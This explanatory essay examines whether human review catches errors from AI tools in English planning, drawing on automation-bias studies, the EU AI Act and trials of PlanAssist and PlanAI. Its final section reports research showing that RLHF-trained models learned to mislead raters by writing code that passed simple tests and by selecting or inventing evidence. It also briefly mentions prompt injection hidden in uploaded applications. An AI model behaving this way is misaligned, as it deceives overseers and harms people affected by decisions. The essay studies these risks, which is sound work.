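People can also give a machine's answer too little weight and still make less effort because of it. Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and Alexander Wolitzky found both in an online fact-checking experiment, in which participants used an AI's predictions to help them judge whether statements were true. Participants moved less towards the AI's prediction than its accuracy warranted, mainly because they overrated their own information. They also put less effort into finding out for themselves when the AI was confident.

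Suppose a fact-checker who is right 70 per cent of the time concludes from their own research that a statement is true, while an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time says it is false. If their errors are independent, the chance that the statement is true is about 21 per cent. A fact-checker who settles on 45 per cent has given the AI too little weight. If they also did less research because the AI sounded confident, their own view may deserve less weight than usual. An employer who saw only the final answers might think the fact-checker had shown good independent judgement.

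Agarwal and colleagues found that showing people the AI's predictions brought almost no benefit overall. This result comes from one task with paid online participants, but it is a reason not to treat overrides as a sign of careful checking.

### Child-welfare screeners

The best evidence that working officials can catch a machine's mistakes comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports to the county's hotline that a child may be in danger, a call screener decides whether to pass the case to investigators. Since 2016, screeners have had a computer score that estimates the risk from the county's records.

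For a time, a technical fault caused the program to miscalculate some of the scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores the screeners had seen with what they should have been. The screeners were less likely to go along with a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Their decisions had changed after the county introduced the program, so they weren't simply ignoring it.

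The fault, not an experimenter, decided which scores were wrong, so those cases might have been unusual in other ways. The screeners also didn't catch every error. But the stakes were real, unlike those in the flight task, and the screeners had good evidence of their own. They dealt with the caller's allegation as part of the job and could look at the family's records, so they could learn something that contradicted the score without first suspecting it. In the flight task, students had to turn away from the joystick to check.

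### Help from language models

Language models can explain, draft and answer questions as well as give a score. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned researchers to teams that tried to reproduce published results in social science. Some teams worked without AI, some had a language model to help them and some left most of the work to the model.

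Teams with help from the model had no measurable advantage and found fewer major errors than teams without it. Working autonomously, the AI reproduced 37 per cent of results, which Brodeur and colleagues treat as a lower bound on what AI can do. Newer models would almost certainly do better, but they are less certain to help people find more errors, because users have less reason to look for errors when a model is right more often.

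The experiment doesn't show why the assisted teams missed more. They may have believed a wrong answer, looked only at what the model pointed out, or lost time writing instructions for it. Nobody planted errors in the model's advice, so the result shows the effect of having an assistant and is only indirect evidence about whether people follow wrong advice.

### How much of this applies to planners

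No published experiment seems to have given planning officers wrong advice from a machine and counted how many followed it. The closest evidence comes from the studies of the Dutch civil servants, the Greek teachers and the Pennsylvania screeners, whose findings differ on how serious the problem is. Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) quotes one of the researchers behind the Greek experiment as saying that whether human oversight works "tends to get assumed instead of being tested", which is still true of planning.

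Workload is the condition with the strongest support, at least in laboratories. But the students in the flight task had seconds to respond, whereas a planning officer usually has weeks. The competition for attention might still carry over to planning. An officer with a large caseload has to choose which parts of each file to read properly, and a part that a tool has already marked as satisfactory is an obvious one to skip.

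Correcting a tool probably takes more effort in planning than in any of these experiments. Typing a number takes seconds, whereas an officer who disagrees with a tool may have to find evidence, write reasons and go back to the applicant. This should make officers more likely to accept the tool's advice. Whether they make more mistakes as a result will depend on how good the tool is, as it did for the people checking emissions figures.

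The evidence on prior belief is mixed. People who viewed AI favourably missed more errors in one large experiment, but the Greek teachers accepted an AI's harsh scores despite their distrust. Selective adherence appeared among the Dutch public but not among officials. A planning department therefore can't assume that staff who are sceptical of AI will be the best at catching its errors.

A tool's record of reliability probably matters more over months than over days. Beck and colleagues made the first three AI suggestions all correct for some participants and all wrong for others, and this had no clear effect on how people treated the next seven. A council that shows new users a few of the tool's mistakes on the first morning may therefore not change much about how they treat its advice. People in the algorithm aversion experiments saw the algorithm fail, but planners may not, because a traffic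 forecast can take ten years to go wrong and the officer who relied on it may have another job by then. Algorithm aversion is therefore less likely in planning than in work with quick feedback, except when a tool makes a mistake that anyone can see, such as putting a house in the wrong street.

The experience in Allegheny County is most relevant to officers who visit the site, read the objections and know the area, because they may come across contrary evidence without looking for it. Councillors who read one paragraph in a committee report saying that the junction can take the traffic have no such evidence unless a resident or colleague brings it to them.

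## Does requiring a human decision catch the errors?

Governments often allow automated tools on the condition that a person makes the final decision. English planning already meets this condition, because an officer or a committee decides every application. The condition reduces mistakes only if the person corrects more of the tool's errors than they introduce by changing its good recommendations.

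### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a tool recommends approving or refusing each of 1,000 applications and gets 50 of them wrong. A reviewer corrects 30 per cent of the errors, or 15, but also wrongly overturns 2 per cent of the 950 correct recommendations, which adds 19 errors. The total rises from 50 to 54, so the council would have made fewer mistakes by accepting every recommendation.

Wrongly overturning 2 per cent seems minor beside catching 30 per cent, but it applies to 19 times as many cases. Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of errors the reviewer catches, and f the share of sound recommendations the reviewer overturns. Review reduces the number of errors only if:

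c ÷ f > (1 − e) ÷ e

In the example, the right-hand side is 19, so a reviewer who wrongly overturns 2 per cent must catch more than 38 per cent of the errors. A reviewer who catches 30 per cent of the errors must wrongly overturn less than about 1.6 per cent.

| Share of the tool's recommendations that are wrong | Catch rate needed if the reviewer wrongly overturns 2 per cent |
|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 8 per cent |
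| 10 per cent | 18 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 38 per cent |
| 2 per cent | 98 per cent |
| 1 per cent | Impossible |

The better the tool, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on it, even one who stays as alert as ever.

For yes-or-no decisions, the rule means that review reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. The reviewer in the example got 15 of 34 overrides right.

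Some errors are usually more serious than others, which a simple count ignores. A house that the council wrongly approves on a flood plain may stand for a century, whereas an applicant can appeal against a wrongful refusal. Even though the reviewer adds more errors than they catch, the review does more good than harm if the caught errors would have been, on average, more than about 1.3 times as harmful as the added ones (19 ÷ 15). The benefit must also justify the officers' time, which comes to 333 hours for 1,000 applications at 20 minutes each.

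In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an overview for general readers, gives a hypothetical example of a medical tool that diagnoses 90 per cent of patients correctly and doctors who diagnose 80 per cent correctly. If their mistakes are independent and each diagnosis is a yes or a no, doctor and tool will disagree on 26 of every 100 patients, and the tool will be right about 18 of them. Doctors who trust themselves in every disagreement will still be right only 80 per cent of the time. To do better than the tool, they have to recognise the eight patients about whom they are right and the tool is wrong.

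### Ben Green's critique

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) makes the best-known case against relying on this kind of review. Green surveyed 41 policies. Some forbid decisions made solely by a machine, while others require that officials keep their discretion or have "meaningful" input. All of them depend on people being able to oversee algorithms effectively, and Green concluded from the research that people mostly can't.

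He also argued that the policies can do harm by making a flawed tool look legitimate without improving it. A council might hesitate to buy a tool that gets one case in 20 wrong. If the rules require an officer to review each recommendation, the council can buy the tool and consider the problem solved.

Requiring a human decision can also shift the blame to the reviewer. In the example above, all 54 wrong decisions carry the reviewer's name, although 35 of them began as the tool's errors. The supplier can say that the reviewer made the final decision, and so can the managers who bought the tool and set the reviewer's caseload.

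Some laws have given organisations a reason to involve a person in automated decisions, even if that person does very little. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) points out that certain rights in EU data-protection law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing. An EU proposal on liability for AI, since withdrawn, would have excluded systems in which a human played a role. The paper suggests that anyone told that a system has a "human in the loop" should ask what effect the human has and whether anyone has demonstrated that effect.

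In-Mind reports strong evidence that people are more willing to accept AI when a human is involved, but only limited evidence that the human makes it safer. Residents who hear that an officer checked every recommendation could therefore have more confidence in that check than the evidence supports.

Green wants institutions to do much of the job that these policies give to individual reviewers. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without democratic approval. This would put the burden on the people who choose the tool, which seems right, but it would be a lot of work for a small council that only wants software to check whether drawings have a scale bar.

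### Other reasons to have a person decide

Requiring a human decision also provides legal accountability, even if the reviewer catches no errors. A court can quash a planning permission because an identifiable public body granted it and has to answer for it. This is a reason to hold the council responsible rather than blame whichever officer handled the file last, so it doesn't really conflict with Green's argument.

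Human discretion also matters in unusual cases. Suppose a council's policy limits rear extensions to four metres. A tool correctly measures a proposed extension at 4.6 metres and recommends refusal, but the officer has visited the house and knows that the extra space is for turning a wheelchair. Approving the extension may well be the right decision, but an evaluator who treats the written policy as the correct answer will count it as a wrongful override. Some of the 19 "errors" in the example could be decisions like this. Others could be favours to applicants the officer likes, since discretion also leaves room for selective adherence.

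The child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, which makes them the best counterexample to Green's pessimism. Like the officer who visited the house, they had information that the computer lacked. Having such information is a much better reason to override the computer than a general feeling that it may be mistaken.

### Do people and machines do better together?

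*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments comparing people working alone, AI working alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) does the same for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers.

Both analyses express differences in standard deviations. If people's scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a difference of −0.23 means the team scores 2.3 points lower.

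| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI against person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If the law requires a person to decide, the council should compare officers who have the tool with officers who don't, and on average AI helps. But a supplier who says human review makes a tool safer is claiming that a person and the tool together do better than the tool alone. In the 2024 analysis, when the AI alone did better than people alone, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54.

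When people were better than the AI, the team beat the people alone by 0.46. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which the AI was 73 per cent accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. People working alone were 55 per cent accurate on the reviews, and with the AI they reached 69 per cent, which was less than the AI scored alone. On the birds, people were 81 per cent accurate alone and 90 per cent accurate with the AI. To get from the AI's 73 per cent to 90, they must have corrected at least 17 of its 27 errors in every 100 pictures. The researchers hypothesise that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

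In over 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a planning officer would. Only three experiments gave the person and the machine separate parts of the job. In planning, software might measure the drawings while the officer judges the effect on the neighbours. The 2026 analysis found better results when people and machines divided the work, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this finding is exploratory, because the experiments that did so may also have differed in other ways.

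The newer figures warrant some caution. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage. Only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone.

Some teams do beat a capable AI. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people solving problems with OpenAI's GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. GPT-4o improved people's performance by 24 percentage points on average, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B improved it by 16. The study attributes success to actively questioning the AI, checking its answers and relying on it to the right degree. But both models date from 2024, and newer ones are far more capable. If the pattern in the 2024 analysis holds, people will find it harder to add anything as models overtake them at a task.

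### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of a possible tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias. It is the only cognitive bias the Act names, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*) believe no earlier EU law named one.

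The Act makes the provider, the company that develops the system, responsible for making this awareness possible. The deployer, such as a council that uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share the provider's duty, because the provider controls the screen design and instructions, but the council controls how many cases each officer handles and how tired they are, which also affect automation bias.

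They also see a considerable risk that providers will treat Article 14 as a duty to display a notice. In the flight-task experiments, a reminder to verify each instruction made no difference, which suggests that a notice would have little effect.

A strong warning could instead make reviewers reject correct advice. The Act doesn't mention algorithm aversion, so a provider has a reason to encourage distrust, while the council and its applicants suffer the consequences of wrongful overrides. Suppose a warning raises the reviewer's catch rate in the earlier example from 30 to 40 per cent, but also raises the rate of wrongful overrides from 2 to 4 per cent. The reviewer now corrects 20 errors but adds 38, and the total number of errors rises to 68.

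Proving a breach would be hard. One bad decision isn't enough, because a careful officer can also make a mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts would probably rely on experts who examine working conditions and the time stamps on decisions. If an officer approved 40 reports in ten minutes, the records would be fairly convincing evidence. But showing that bias changed a decision also requires knowing what the right decision was, and competent planning officers can disagree about that.

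### Which planning tools count as high-risk

Most planning tools probably fall outside Article 14, which applies only to high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk if it belongs to certain regulated products, often as a safety component, or if its use is listed in Annex III. National Law Review names employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the listed fields. Land-use planning isn't on the list, so Annex III doesn't cover a tool merely because it summarises objections, forecasts traffic or ranks housing sites.

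Annex III does list some uses close to planning, including safety components for managing road traffic or supplying water, systems that dispatch firefighters to emergencies, and systems that public authorities use to assess who is eligible for essential benefits and services. An AI system that sent out New York's fire engines would therefore be high-risk, but one that recommended which fire companies to close apparently would not. Even a system with a listed use can be exempt if it does only a narrow or preparatory task and doesn't profile people. Simple formulas written by people, like the square-root law, probably don't count as AI under the Act.

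The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. One reason was that the technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

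The European Commission has also drafted guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, as Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus* notes. The guidelines may settle some of the borderline cases. As of December 2026, no council in the EU has to comply with Article 14 yet, and the Act doesn't bind English councils.

### Whether explanations help

The evidence that explaining a tool's recommendations helps reviewers notice when they are wrong is surprisingly weak. In the 2024 analysis, explanations had no significant effect on how well people and AI performed together. The 2026 analysis found that people gained more from AI when it gave explanations, but it doesn't report that explanations helped teams outperform the better of the person or the AI working alone.

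Romeo and Conti's *Exploring Automation Bias in Human–AI Collaboration* (*AI & Society*, 2025) reviewed 35 studies published since 2015. It concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users but often fail to make decisions more accurate or reduce automation bias. Explanations that were misleading, too technical or too demanding could even strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who knew little about AI.

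Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, tried to find out how this happens. They asked 200 people online to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants made a first judgment, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. About half of them also saw how much the car's features had contributed to the recommendation. The AI was 98 per cent accurate until the researchers altered some of its input data so that it was right only half the time.

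On average, each participant gave up a correct answer for wrong advice about once and corrected a wrong answer only 0.6 times, so the AI's advice made their answers slightly worse. Participants who saw explanations found the AI more transparent. Matschak and colleagues then estimated how this perception was related to accepting wrong advice:

- Directly, people who found the AI more transparent accepted less wrong advice (−0.26).
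- They also considered the AI more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes went with accepting more wrong advice (+0.43 together).
- Overall, finding the AI more transparent went with accepting slightly more wrong advice (+0.17).

This is weaker evidence against explanations than it looks. The researchers assigned only the explanations at random and measured transparency, trust and responsibility with a questionnaire after the task, so people who had already decided to follow the AI may have described it more favourably. The simple correlation between seeing explanations and accepting wrong advice was 0.105, which could easily be chance in a group of 200. The experiment doesn't show that explanations made people accept more errors, but there is also no sign that explanations helped people avoid them.

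An explanation might not help an officer catch a tool's error. Suppose a tool recommends approving a house, with the explanation that the site is outside the flood zone. If the tool used an old flood map, the explanation describes its reasoning accurately and gives the officer one more reason not to check the new map.

### A formula that outsiders could recalculate

An explanation mainly helps the person reviewing a recommendation. A system is contestable if other people can also challenge its inputs, rules or results and get them changed. England tested this in August 2020, when the government proposed a new formula for how many homes each district should plan for. It published the formula in a consultation paper, *Changes to the current planning system*:

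homes a year = baseline × (1 + 0.25 × (R − 4) ÷ 4 + 0.25 × (R − P))

The baseline was the district's projected yearly growth in households or 0.5 per cent of its existing homes, whichever was higher. R was the ratio of local house prices to local earnings, and P was the same ratio ten years earlier.

An invented district has 60,000 homes, projected growth of 250 households a year and a baseline of 300 homes a year. If house prices have risen over a decade from nine to 12 times earnings, the multiplier is 1 + 0.5 + 0.75, or 2.25, and the district has to plan for 675 homes a year. Without the 0.75 for the rise in prices, the figure would be 450. Anyone with a spreadsheet could see that the rise accounted for a third of the total.

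The government gave a national total of about 337,000 homes a year. Lichfields, a planning consultancy, used official statistics to calculate the figures for individual districts and found steep increases in much of southern England and lower numbers for some northern cities. Conservative MPs attacked the proposal as a "mutant algorithm", a phrase the prime minister had just used for that summer's formula for grading exams. In December 2020 the government dropped the new formula, kept the previous one and added 35 per cent to the figures for England's 20 largest cities and towns.

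The critics had the rule, the data and a consultation before the formula came into force, and nobody needed software to explain the formula's reasoning. They also included people with a strong motive to look for faults, a motive that an officer with a large caseload may not have.

The withdrawal doesn't prove that the formula was wrong. Many of its opponents objected to the number of homes in their own constituencies, and high prices are a reasonable sign that a place needs more homes. The extra 35 per cent for cities was no easier to justify from evidence than the formula. Opponents exposed the formula's consequences by contesting it, and the government then made a political choice about them.

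Who complained also mattered, because the government needed those MPs' votes. When a tool wrongly marks a householder's application for refusal, the householder usually has no consultancy or group of MPs to help. But the householder knows the house, and can correct a wrong measurement if the council discloses the tool's figure before deciding the application.

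## How can an AI-drafted report mislead a planning officer?

In some English councils, a planning officer who opens a householder application may now find a draft assessment by PlanAssist, an AI tool that the government is developing with Google DeepMind, Google Cloud and the British company Faculty. The tool, formerly called Augmented Planning Decisions, covers householder applications, which are for work on a single home, such as an extension or a loft conversion. The officer still makes the decision, but can start from the AI's draft instead of the documents.

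### From application to draft

PlanAssist takes in the applicant's text, drawings and photographs and checks that nothing required is missing. According to *PlanAssist Cuts UK Planning Time by 58% in Pilots* (Blake, 2026), the tool then looks for constraints on the site, such as a listed building or a protected tree, and compares the proposal with local and national policy. It summarises earlier decisions on the property and comments from the public, then drafts a recommendation. Officers assess every problem it flags.

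In *Here's how the government is using AI*, O'Malley says the prototype divides this work among many AI "agents". One might identify the type of house, while another measures a single wall or finds one piece of guidance. Faculty also planned "judge" agents to criticise the others' work before an officer saw it. The officer gets a conclusion on each criterion, with a link to the policy or law behind it, and can accept or change each conclusion.

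Small tasks are easier to get right, but a report needs many of them. If an assessment depends on 30 facts and the agents have an independent 99 per cent chance of getting each one right, all 30 will be right in only 74 per cent of reports. At 99.9 per cent, the figure is 97 per cent. A judge agent can catch a slip by checking the original drawing, but it will pass a wrong fact if it relies on the same out-of-date map as the agent it is checking.

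The government put the work out to tender in November 2025. Bidders had to build a working prototype, and planners helped to judge the results, according to MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026), a blog post from the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG). *AI tool to slash planning decision times*, a government press release from June 2026, puts the contract at £8.2 million. Trials began in Barnet, Camden and Dorset in May 2026.

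Twelve more councils are joining in three groups for a 12-month test on live applications. Urbanist Architecture's *Will AI really speed up planning applications?* (2026) lists them as Ashford, Bristol, Cumberland, Lambeth, Newcastle, North Lincolnshire, Nottingham, Redbridge, Rochdale, South Gloucestershire, Stoke-on-Trent and Westminster. If the tests go well, the government intends to offer PlanAssist to every council in England by the end of 2027, though councils will be free to refuse it.

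Planning Portal's *Planning news 6 November 2025* (2025) reported that the government meant to start with householder cases, such as extensions and lofts, and then add other types of application. The ministry also has a long-term goal of "near instant processing for routine decisions", while promising that a human officer will always be involved. Both seem possible only if the officer does little more than sign off routine cases.

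### Why councils want help

Planning departments are short of staff. *Planning staff shortages threaten 1.5 million homes target, warns union* (Eichler, 2026) reports research by the union UNISON that found one in ten council planning posts in England vacant. Research by the Royal Institute of British Architects in late 2025 found that 80 per cent of practices had significant delays because of planning backlogs, and more than 10 per cent had abandoned projects.

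Planning officers spend much of their time searching for information. In Enfield, gathering the data for a case can take up to a week of the eight-week process, according to the Digital Planning Directory. Officers there search at least three sources by hand, and about 90 domestic applications arrive each week.

People who work like this make mistakes without AI too. If Enfield's officers overlooked something important in one case in 100, they would do so about 47 times a year. A tool that searched the same records every time and missed something in one case in 200 would halve that number, provided officers didn't become less careful. It could also make decisions more consistent, because two officers may remember different precedents or read the same policy differently. These are good reasons to test PlanAssist, but they depend on the officers' and the tool's error rates, neither of which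 seems to be public.

### What the 58 per cent measures

The best-known result from the trials is a 58 per cent time saving, but sources describe it differently. Larter and Thacker, writing for Google DeepMind, say PlanAssist reduced householder assessment times by "up to" 58 per cent. Urbanist Architecture says that Google describes the figure as a reduction in the average time officers spend on assessment tasks, and that the government applies it to "key planning tasks". The maximum saving could be much larger than the average. If three councils had saved 58, 40 and 25 per cent, the saving would be "up to 58 per cent" but 41 per cent on average.

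On any of these readings, the figure measures officers' work, not the wait for a decision, which the government wants to cut from eight weeks to four. Suppose an officer spends five hours on an application over eight weeks. Saving 58 per cent of those hours frees 2.9 hours, but the officer still has to wait for neighbours' comments and the applicant's revised drawings. The wait will fall substantially only if officers use the saved hours to shorten the queue of applications.

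Milton Keynes has published figures on both officers' work and waiting times from a pilot of a different tool, Valon, which helps officers validate applications (check that they are complete). Officers said they validated applications 60 to 80 per cent faster. The waiting times below come from the Local Government Association's *Milton Keynes City Council and Valon*.

| Stage | Before the pilot | During the pilot | Reduction |
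|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt to validation | 15.8 days | 7.6 days | 52 per cent |
| Validation to decision | 53.1 days | 43.2 days | 19 per cent |
| Both stages | 68.9 days | 50.8 days | 26 per cent |

A reduction of 18 days is well worth having, but most of the calendar time comes after validation, where a before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the improvement was due to Valon. The council also estimated that it could redirect 1,360 officer hours a year, but that assumes the 80 per cent saving. At 60 per cent, it would be 1,020 hours.

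Officers who check less also finish sooner, so the time saved doesn't show whether the drafts are right. To judge that, a council would need to know how often the drafts are wrong, how often they leave something out and how often officers change the recommendation. No such rates for PlanAssist appear to be public. At the start of December 2026, none of the recent ministry posts listed in MHCLG Digital's *Digital Planning* reported them.

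### An officer without a committee

Since the National Scheme of Delegation took effect on 31 October 2026, councillors can no longer overrule an officer on a householder application. The regulations divide planning applications into two groups. LSH's *Planning delegation reforms* (2026) explains that officers must decide everything in the first group, which includes householder applications and minor housing and commercial schemes. Committees can still consider some applications in the second.

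Councils used to set their own rules for which applications went to committee. In many places a councillor could "call in" an application, or a certain number of objections would send it there automatically. Stephens Scown's *National Scheme of Delegation* says the scheme reduces the scope for both. The minister's stated reason was to bring more consistency and certainty about who decides, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 26th March 2026* (2026).

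Officers already decided the great majority of householder applications, so the scheme changes little for an uncontroversial loft conversion. It matters in the few cases where a neighbour or councillor thought something had gone wrong. A committee that saw only a short report was a weak check, but the meeting gave objectors a chance to tell councillors what the report had left out.

Only applicants can appeal to an inspector, so a neighbour who wants to challenge an approval has to go to court. The officer who reads the draft, perhaps with a senior colleague who countersigns it, is therefore usually the last person to check the facts behind an approval.

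### A constraint that never appears

In English planning trials, AI tools have already filed comments under the wrong policy and written summaries that hid how many people had raised an issue. Most of the other ways a draft could mislead an officer are plausible, but nobody seems to have documented them in PlanAssist. The hardest problem to notice is a constraint that the draft doesn't mention.

PlanAssist's links to its sources are a sensible protection against a misquoted policy, because an officer can click on one and read the original. They don't help when the report leaves out a constraint, because there is no sentence to attach a link to. An officer can then miss the constraint, which is the same kind of omission error the students in the flight task made when their aid failed to announce an event.

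A constraint can go missing before PlanAssist starts work. Many councils still keep old tree orders and conservation-area maps on paper or in scanned files. The government's other planning tool, Extract, turns them into digital data. O'Malley describes the steps:

- Google's Gemini model reads the text, including notes in the margins.
- An image model from Meta picks out the shapes drawn on the map.
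- Gemini reads the street names, and the program looks them up in modern maps to find the place.
- Another image model matches points on the old map with points on the modern one, so that the program can put each shape in its proper position.

Extract takes an average of one minute and 42 seconds, compared with up to two hours by hand. An officer then checks the result and can redraw the shapes. MHCLG Digital's *Extract is here* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of cases needed only minor edits, which implies that about a third needed more. By mid-June, 50 councils were using Extract and had processed over 1,000 documents, mostly tree orders. The government expects it to save an average council about 255 hours.

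Most of these projects haven't published even the share of cases that needed editing, and that figure counts only the faults that officers noticed. An officer in Stoke-on-Trent said that Extract was 100 per cent accurate on a small sample, but a small sample can't rule out occasional mistakes.

Suppose Extract mistakenly maps a protected oak to the neighbouring garden, the officer checking the map doesn't notice, and the council publishes the data. A year later, somebody applies to build over the oak's roots, and PlanAssist finds no protected tree on the site. Its draft doesn't mention trees, so it contains no false statement about them. An officer who visits the garden will see the oak but may assume it isn't protected. Urbanist Architecture makes the general point that a restriction may exist even if it is missing from a dataset.

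MHCLG Digital's *Data-driven development management* (2026) says that some of the details councils need from planning applications are incomplete, or hard to find or understand. The ministry is consulting until 30 December 2026 on a compulsory data standard. The standard would make it easier for software to spot a blank field, but not a field that the applicant has filled in wrongly.

### One mistake in many councils

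A draft can quote a policy correctly and still apply it wrongly. In an invented example, a council allows rear extensions of up to four metres beyond the wall of the original house. The owner wants to add 3.5 metres to a house that already has a two-metre extension from the 1990s. The new work would reach 5.5 metres from the original wall, which breaks the limit. A tool that measures from the present back wall gets 3.5 metres and reports that the plan complies. An officer who checks the link and the figure would miss the error, because the link leads to the right policy and the figure matches the drawing.

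Officers make this mistake too, but they don't all make it at once. The government counts about 350,000 planning applications a year in England, of which nearly 70 per cent, or roughly 240,000, are householder applications. If every council used the same tool and one householder application in 50 depended on the position of the original wall, a single misreading could affect 4,800 cases a year. Officers in different councils might each see only one or two and take them for isolated mistakes.

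A shared mistake is also easier to fix than the private habits of several thousand officers. Once somebody finds it, the developer can correct the tool for everyone, and councils can search for the earlier decisions it affected. But councils can do this search only if they kept the drafts and recorded which version of the tool wrote each one.

Urbanist Architecture, a practice that prepares planning applications, lists other ways a draft could go wrong. An assessment might still discuss an upstairs window that the applicant has removed from the latest drawings. An applicant might also hide instructions to the AI in an uploaded document, known as prompt injection. This second risk is unusual because it lets someone outside the council bias the draft on purpose. The practice presents both as illustrations and does not report that either has happened.

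### An objection that drops out

PlanAI, a tool from the University of Liverpool and the shared planning service for Greater Cambridge, summarises responses to consultations on planning policy. Local Government Lawyer's *New AI planning tool summarised thousands of public consultation pages in minutes* reports that in the first trial, PlanAI summarised each of 320 submissions and wrote an overview in 16 minutes. Planners took over 60 hours to log and summarise the same submissions, including over 18 hours on the summaries, and wrote no overview. The project team said there were no noticeable differences between PlanAI's summaries and the planners'.

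The ministry then paid £45,000 to test PlanAI with five more authorities (MHCLG Digital, *Stress testing an AI tool to explore its potential*, 2026). *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (MHCLG Digital, 2026) reports efficiency gains of about 90 per cent, but also some faults. Greenwich had 3,000 comments from 600 people, and PlanAI attached some of them to the wrong policies. Overlapping policies made this worse. Elsewhere in the pilots, some of the first reports on themes didn't distinguish issues that many people had raised from those that few had. Removing personal details, formatting the data and rerunning the tool took some authorities two to three weeks.

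The second fault would matter a good deal to a councillor. If 400 people wrote about traffic and two wrote about bins, it is accurate to report that residents raised concerns about traffic and bin storage, but a councillor reading that could not tell that far more people were worried about traffic. Officers caught both faults, and the ministry published them, so the pilots are also evidence that officers can catch such mistakes when they expect a first draft and have time to check it.

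In a single householder application, a summary could mislead by leaving out an objection that only one person raised. Officers are supposed to weigh what an objection says, not how many people make it. Suppose eleven neighbours send well-written letters about the look of the street, and one sends a badly spelled note about a shared drain under the site. A summary that reports the main themes may leave out the drain. The neighbour who wrote about it can't tell unless the council publishes the summary, and can no longer ask a councillor to bring the application to committee.

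The Greater Cambridge councils let people opt out of having an AI summarise their response. About 5 per cent did so in a recent consultation, and officers read those responses without AI summaries.

### The football match that never happened

A false statement from an AI system has already reached a British local body through a police report. In October 2025 Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, which includes the city council and the emergency services, decided that supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend a match at Aston Villa the following month. The group relied on advice from West Midlands Police. As evidence of possible trouble, the force's report cited an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham United that had never taken place.

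Craig Guildford, the chief constable, at first told MPs that the force had not used AI. In January 2026 he wrote to correct this, saying that the match had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. He had believed that somebody found it with an ordinary Google search. He retired later that month.

Anyone could have found the mistake in a minute by checking a fixture list. But by the time the claim reached the group, it was a line in a police report, with nothing to show that it came from a chatbot. The senior officer who had to answer for the report didn't know either. A planning officer who reads a PlanAssist draft at least knows that an AI wrote it, but the homeowner, the neighbour and a later court may see only the officer's report, and may not be able to tell which sentences the officer wrote.

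The invented match probably didn't decide the question. Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, found several other inaccuracies in the force's evidence and concluded that confirmation bias had affected its work. The force had looked for evidence to support a ban, and Copilot's answer fitted the conclusion officers already favoured, which may be why nobody checked it.

### Answers that win approval

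A sentence in a draft can also be persuasive without stating any false fact. For example, "the extension would not appear overbearing, given its modest height and distance from the boundary" could come from thousands of officers' reports. Whether it is true of a particular house depends on the neighbour's windows and the slope of the ground. Language models write this kind of sentence easily, and their training may make the problem worse.

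In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, developers ask people to rate a model's answers, then adjust the model to give more of the kind they rate highly. This also rewards mistakes that the raters don't notice. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers, of which 50 are bluntly wrong and 50 cite plausible evidence. If raters approve 20 per cent of the blunt answers and 60 per cent of the plausible ones, they approve 40 in all. If training turns the blunt answers into plausible ones, they will approve 60, although the model is no more accurate.

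Wen, Zhong and colleagues found this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They gave people three to ten minutes to judge either computer programs a model had written or its answers to questions about long texts. After the training, the model was no better at either task, but people accepted its incorrect work more often, by 18 percentage points for the programs and 24 for the answers. It had learned to write faulty programs that still passed the simple tests people tried, and to select or invent evidence for its answers.

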